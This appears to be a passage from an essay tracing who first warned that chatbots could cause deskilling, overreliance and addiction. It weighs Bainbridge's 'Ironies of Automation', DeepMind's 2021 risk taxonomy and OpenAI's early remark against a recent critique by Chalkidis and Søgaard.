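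The frameworks in the MIT repository show a similar pattern, although safety researchers did not write all of them. Slattery and colleagues found overreliance in 33% of the frameworks and loss of human agency in 34%. Only 26% covered dangerous capabilities, the focus of leading companies' safety policies. These counts may miss some mentions. For instance, a 2023 framework by Critch mentions addictive products, but the repository discusses that remark under design failures and does not list the framework as covering human-computer interaction.

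The topic now also appears on the field's forums, which neither search covered. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *A Narrow Review of the Research on AI's Negative Impacts* discusses an essay-writing experiment as a possible sign of deskilling. The AI Alignment Forum has a post called *AI "Brainrot" and the Loss of Cognitive Friction*.

The claim that nobody in the field knew is therefore false, and no new evidence could change that. A weaker claim, that few safety researchers had thought about deskilling before 2025, might still be true. Answers to an open-ended survey question from 2023 or 2024 would help test it, as would internal records showing who at OpenAI read the warning about skills and what they did about it.

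### Earlier warnings

Outsiders pointed out decades earlier that people lose skills when machines take over their work. Bainbridge, in the psychology department of University College London, examined automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge argued that an operator who only watches the machinery gradually loses the ability to run it by hand, because unused skills deteriorate. But the operator has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job demands the most skill.

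Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants manually, and that their successors would never have that chance. Suggested remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift and having them practice on a simulator. Bainbridge had presented an earlier version of the paper in Baden-Baden in September 1982, so that is the date to use in a dispute over priority.

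A search only for "deskilling" could miss much of the research that followed. In a later paper, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automated systems "misuse." Chalkidis and Søgaard do not cite Bainbridge either, but they cite a 2004 paper on trust in automation and an 1881 book on nervous exhaustion. They do not claim to have discovered the risk.

The earliest known warning about dependence on language models came from inside the hubs. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company in London, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They anticipated that people would trust chatbots too much, that private information from conversations could help someone create "addictive applications", and that chatbots might encourage excessive use, as video recommendations do. They also thought some workers might end up checking a model's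 output for errors in jobs that offered little chance to develop skills, a concern close to Bainbridge's point about monitoring. They did not say that users would lose existing skills, a claim OpenAI made fifteen months later.

Chalkidis and Søgaard call the 2022 version of the DeepMind taxonomy seminal, and they use the MIT repository's update of it to show which risks the field neglects. Their list of neglected topics therefore comes partly from researchers at a company they criticise.

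Outsiders do seem to have measured addiction earlier. In 2024, a year before OpenAI's trial with MIT, one study surveyed almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps and another surveyed 529 members of Chinese online communities. But the Chinese study was hardly a safety warning, because it ended by advising developers to strengthen the features it had linked to addiction, as Chalkidis and Søgaard note with some surprise.

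The case for outsiders is stronger for a related risk, psychosis. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in an editorial that chatbots might push vulnerable people towards psychosis. More than two years later, *The scientist who predicted AI psychosis has issued another dire warning* (Dolan, 2026) described how clinicians' experience had made the idea seem less speculative. But psychosis is neither addiction nor loss of skill, so crediting Østergaard with predicting either would mean reading it into the editorial in hindsight.

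Others had already complained of neglect. Strauss and colleagues named addictive features as a research gap in May 2025, a year before the Copenhagen paper. Also in 2025, one of the two FAccT papers argued that lists of AI risks overlook psychological harm.

So outsiders were first on automation in general and probably first to measure addiction to chatbots, but the earliest known warning that using a language model could make people lose skills came from OpenAI. An older text could easily overturn that last finding. A teacher may have published the same worry about an earlier model in 2022, perhaps in a journal that the main databases don't cover. Similarly, a Japanese or Chinese study of companion chatbots from before December 2021 could show that outsiders were first to warn about addiction.

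### Whether other researchers would have been quicker

OpenAI published its remark about lost skills less than four months after releasing ChatGPT, so a more varied field could hardly have warned much sooner about the effects of such a widely used chatbot.

In 2025 and 2026, several people made the argument separately. *When Autonomy Breaks* (March 2025) treated the loss of skills as part of an existential risk. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) has a section on deskilling and came out in the same month as Chalkidis and Søgaard's paper. Readers would still have encountered the warning without their paper, but not its counts.

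Chalkidis and Søgaard are also doubtful examples of outsiders. Copenhagen is not one of the hubs, but Chalkidis co-wrote a 2023 paper for one of the language conferences the two searched. Their case is weak evidence of what people from a different research background would have noticed.

The longer delay came after OpenAI's warning. The studies of doctors and novice programmers date from 2025 and 2026, two or three years later. Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators already knew how to test people without their usual machines, and might have run such studies sooner if AI companies had employed more of them. This supports recruiting from other disciplines, but it does not show that the field needed people from other places, since Bainbridge worked in London.

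The only sign that location mattered comes from China. Chalkidis and Søgaard report that China's recent rules on human-like chatbots include limits on usage time and reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and they know of no other country whose AI rules directly address addiction. Chinese officials may have worried about addiction earlier than others did, or they may regulate technology more readily. Neither explanation shows that Chinese researchers would have raised the topic sooner if they had worked in the hubs.

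So there is no good evidence that a different field would have been quicker, and little evidence against it. Rejected grant applications from 2022 to 2024 could provide evidence if any proposed to measure skill loss among chatbot users. It would also help to compare companies that employed specialists in human-machine interaction before 2023 with companies that didn't, and see which first tested what their users could still do unaided.
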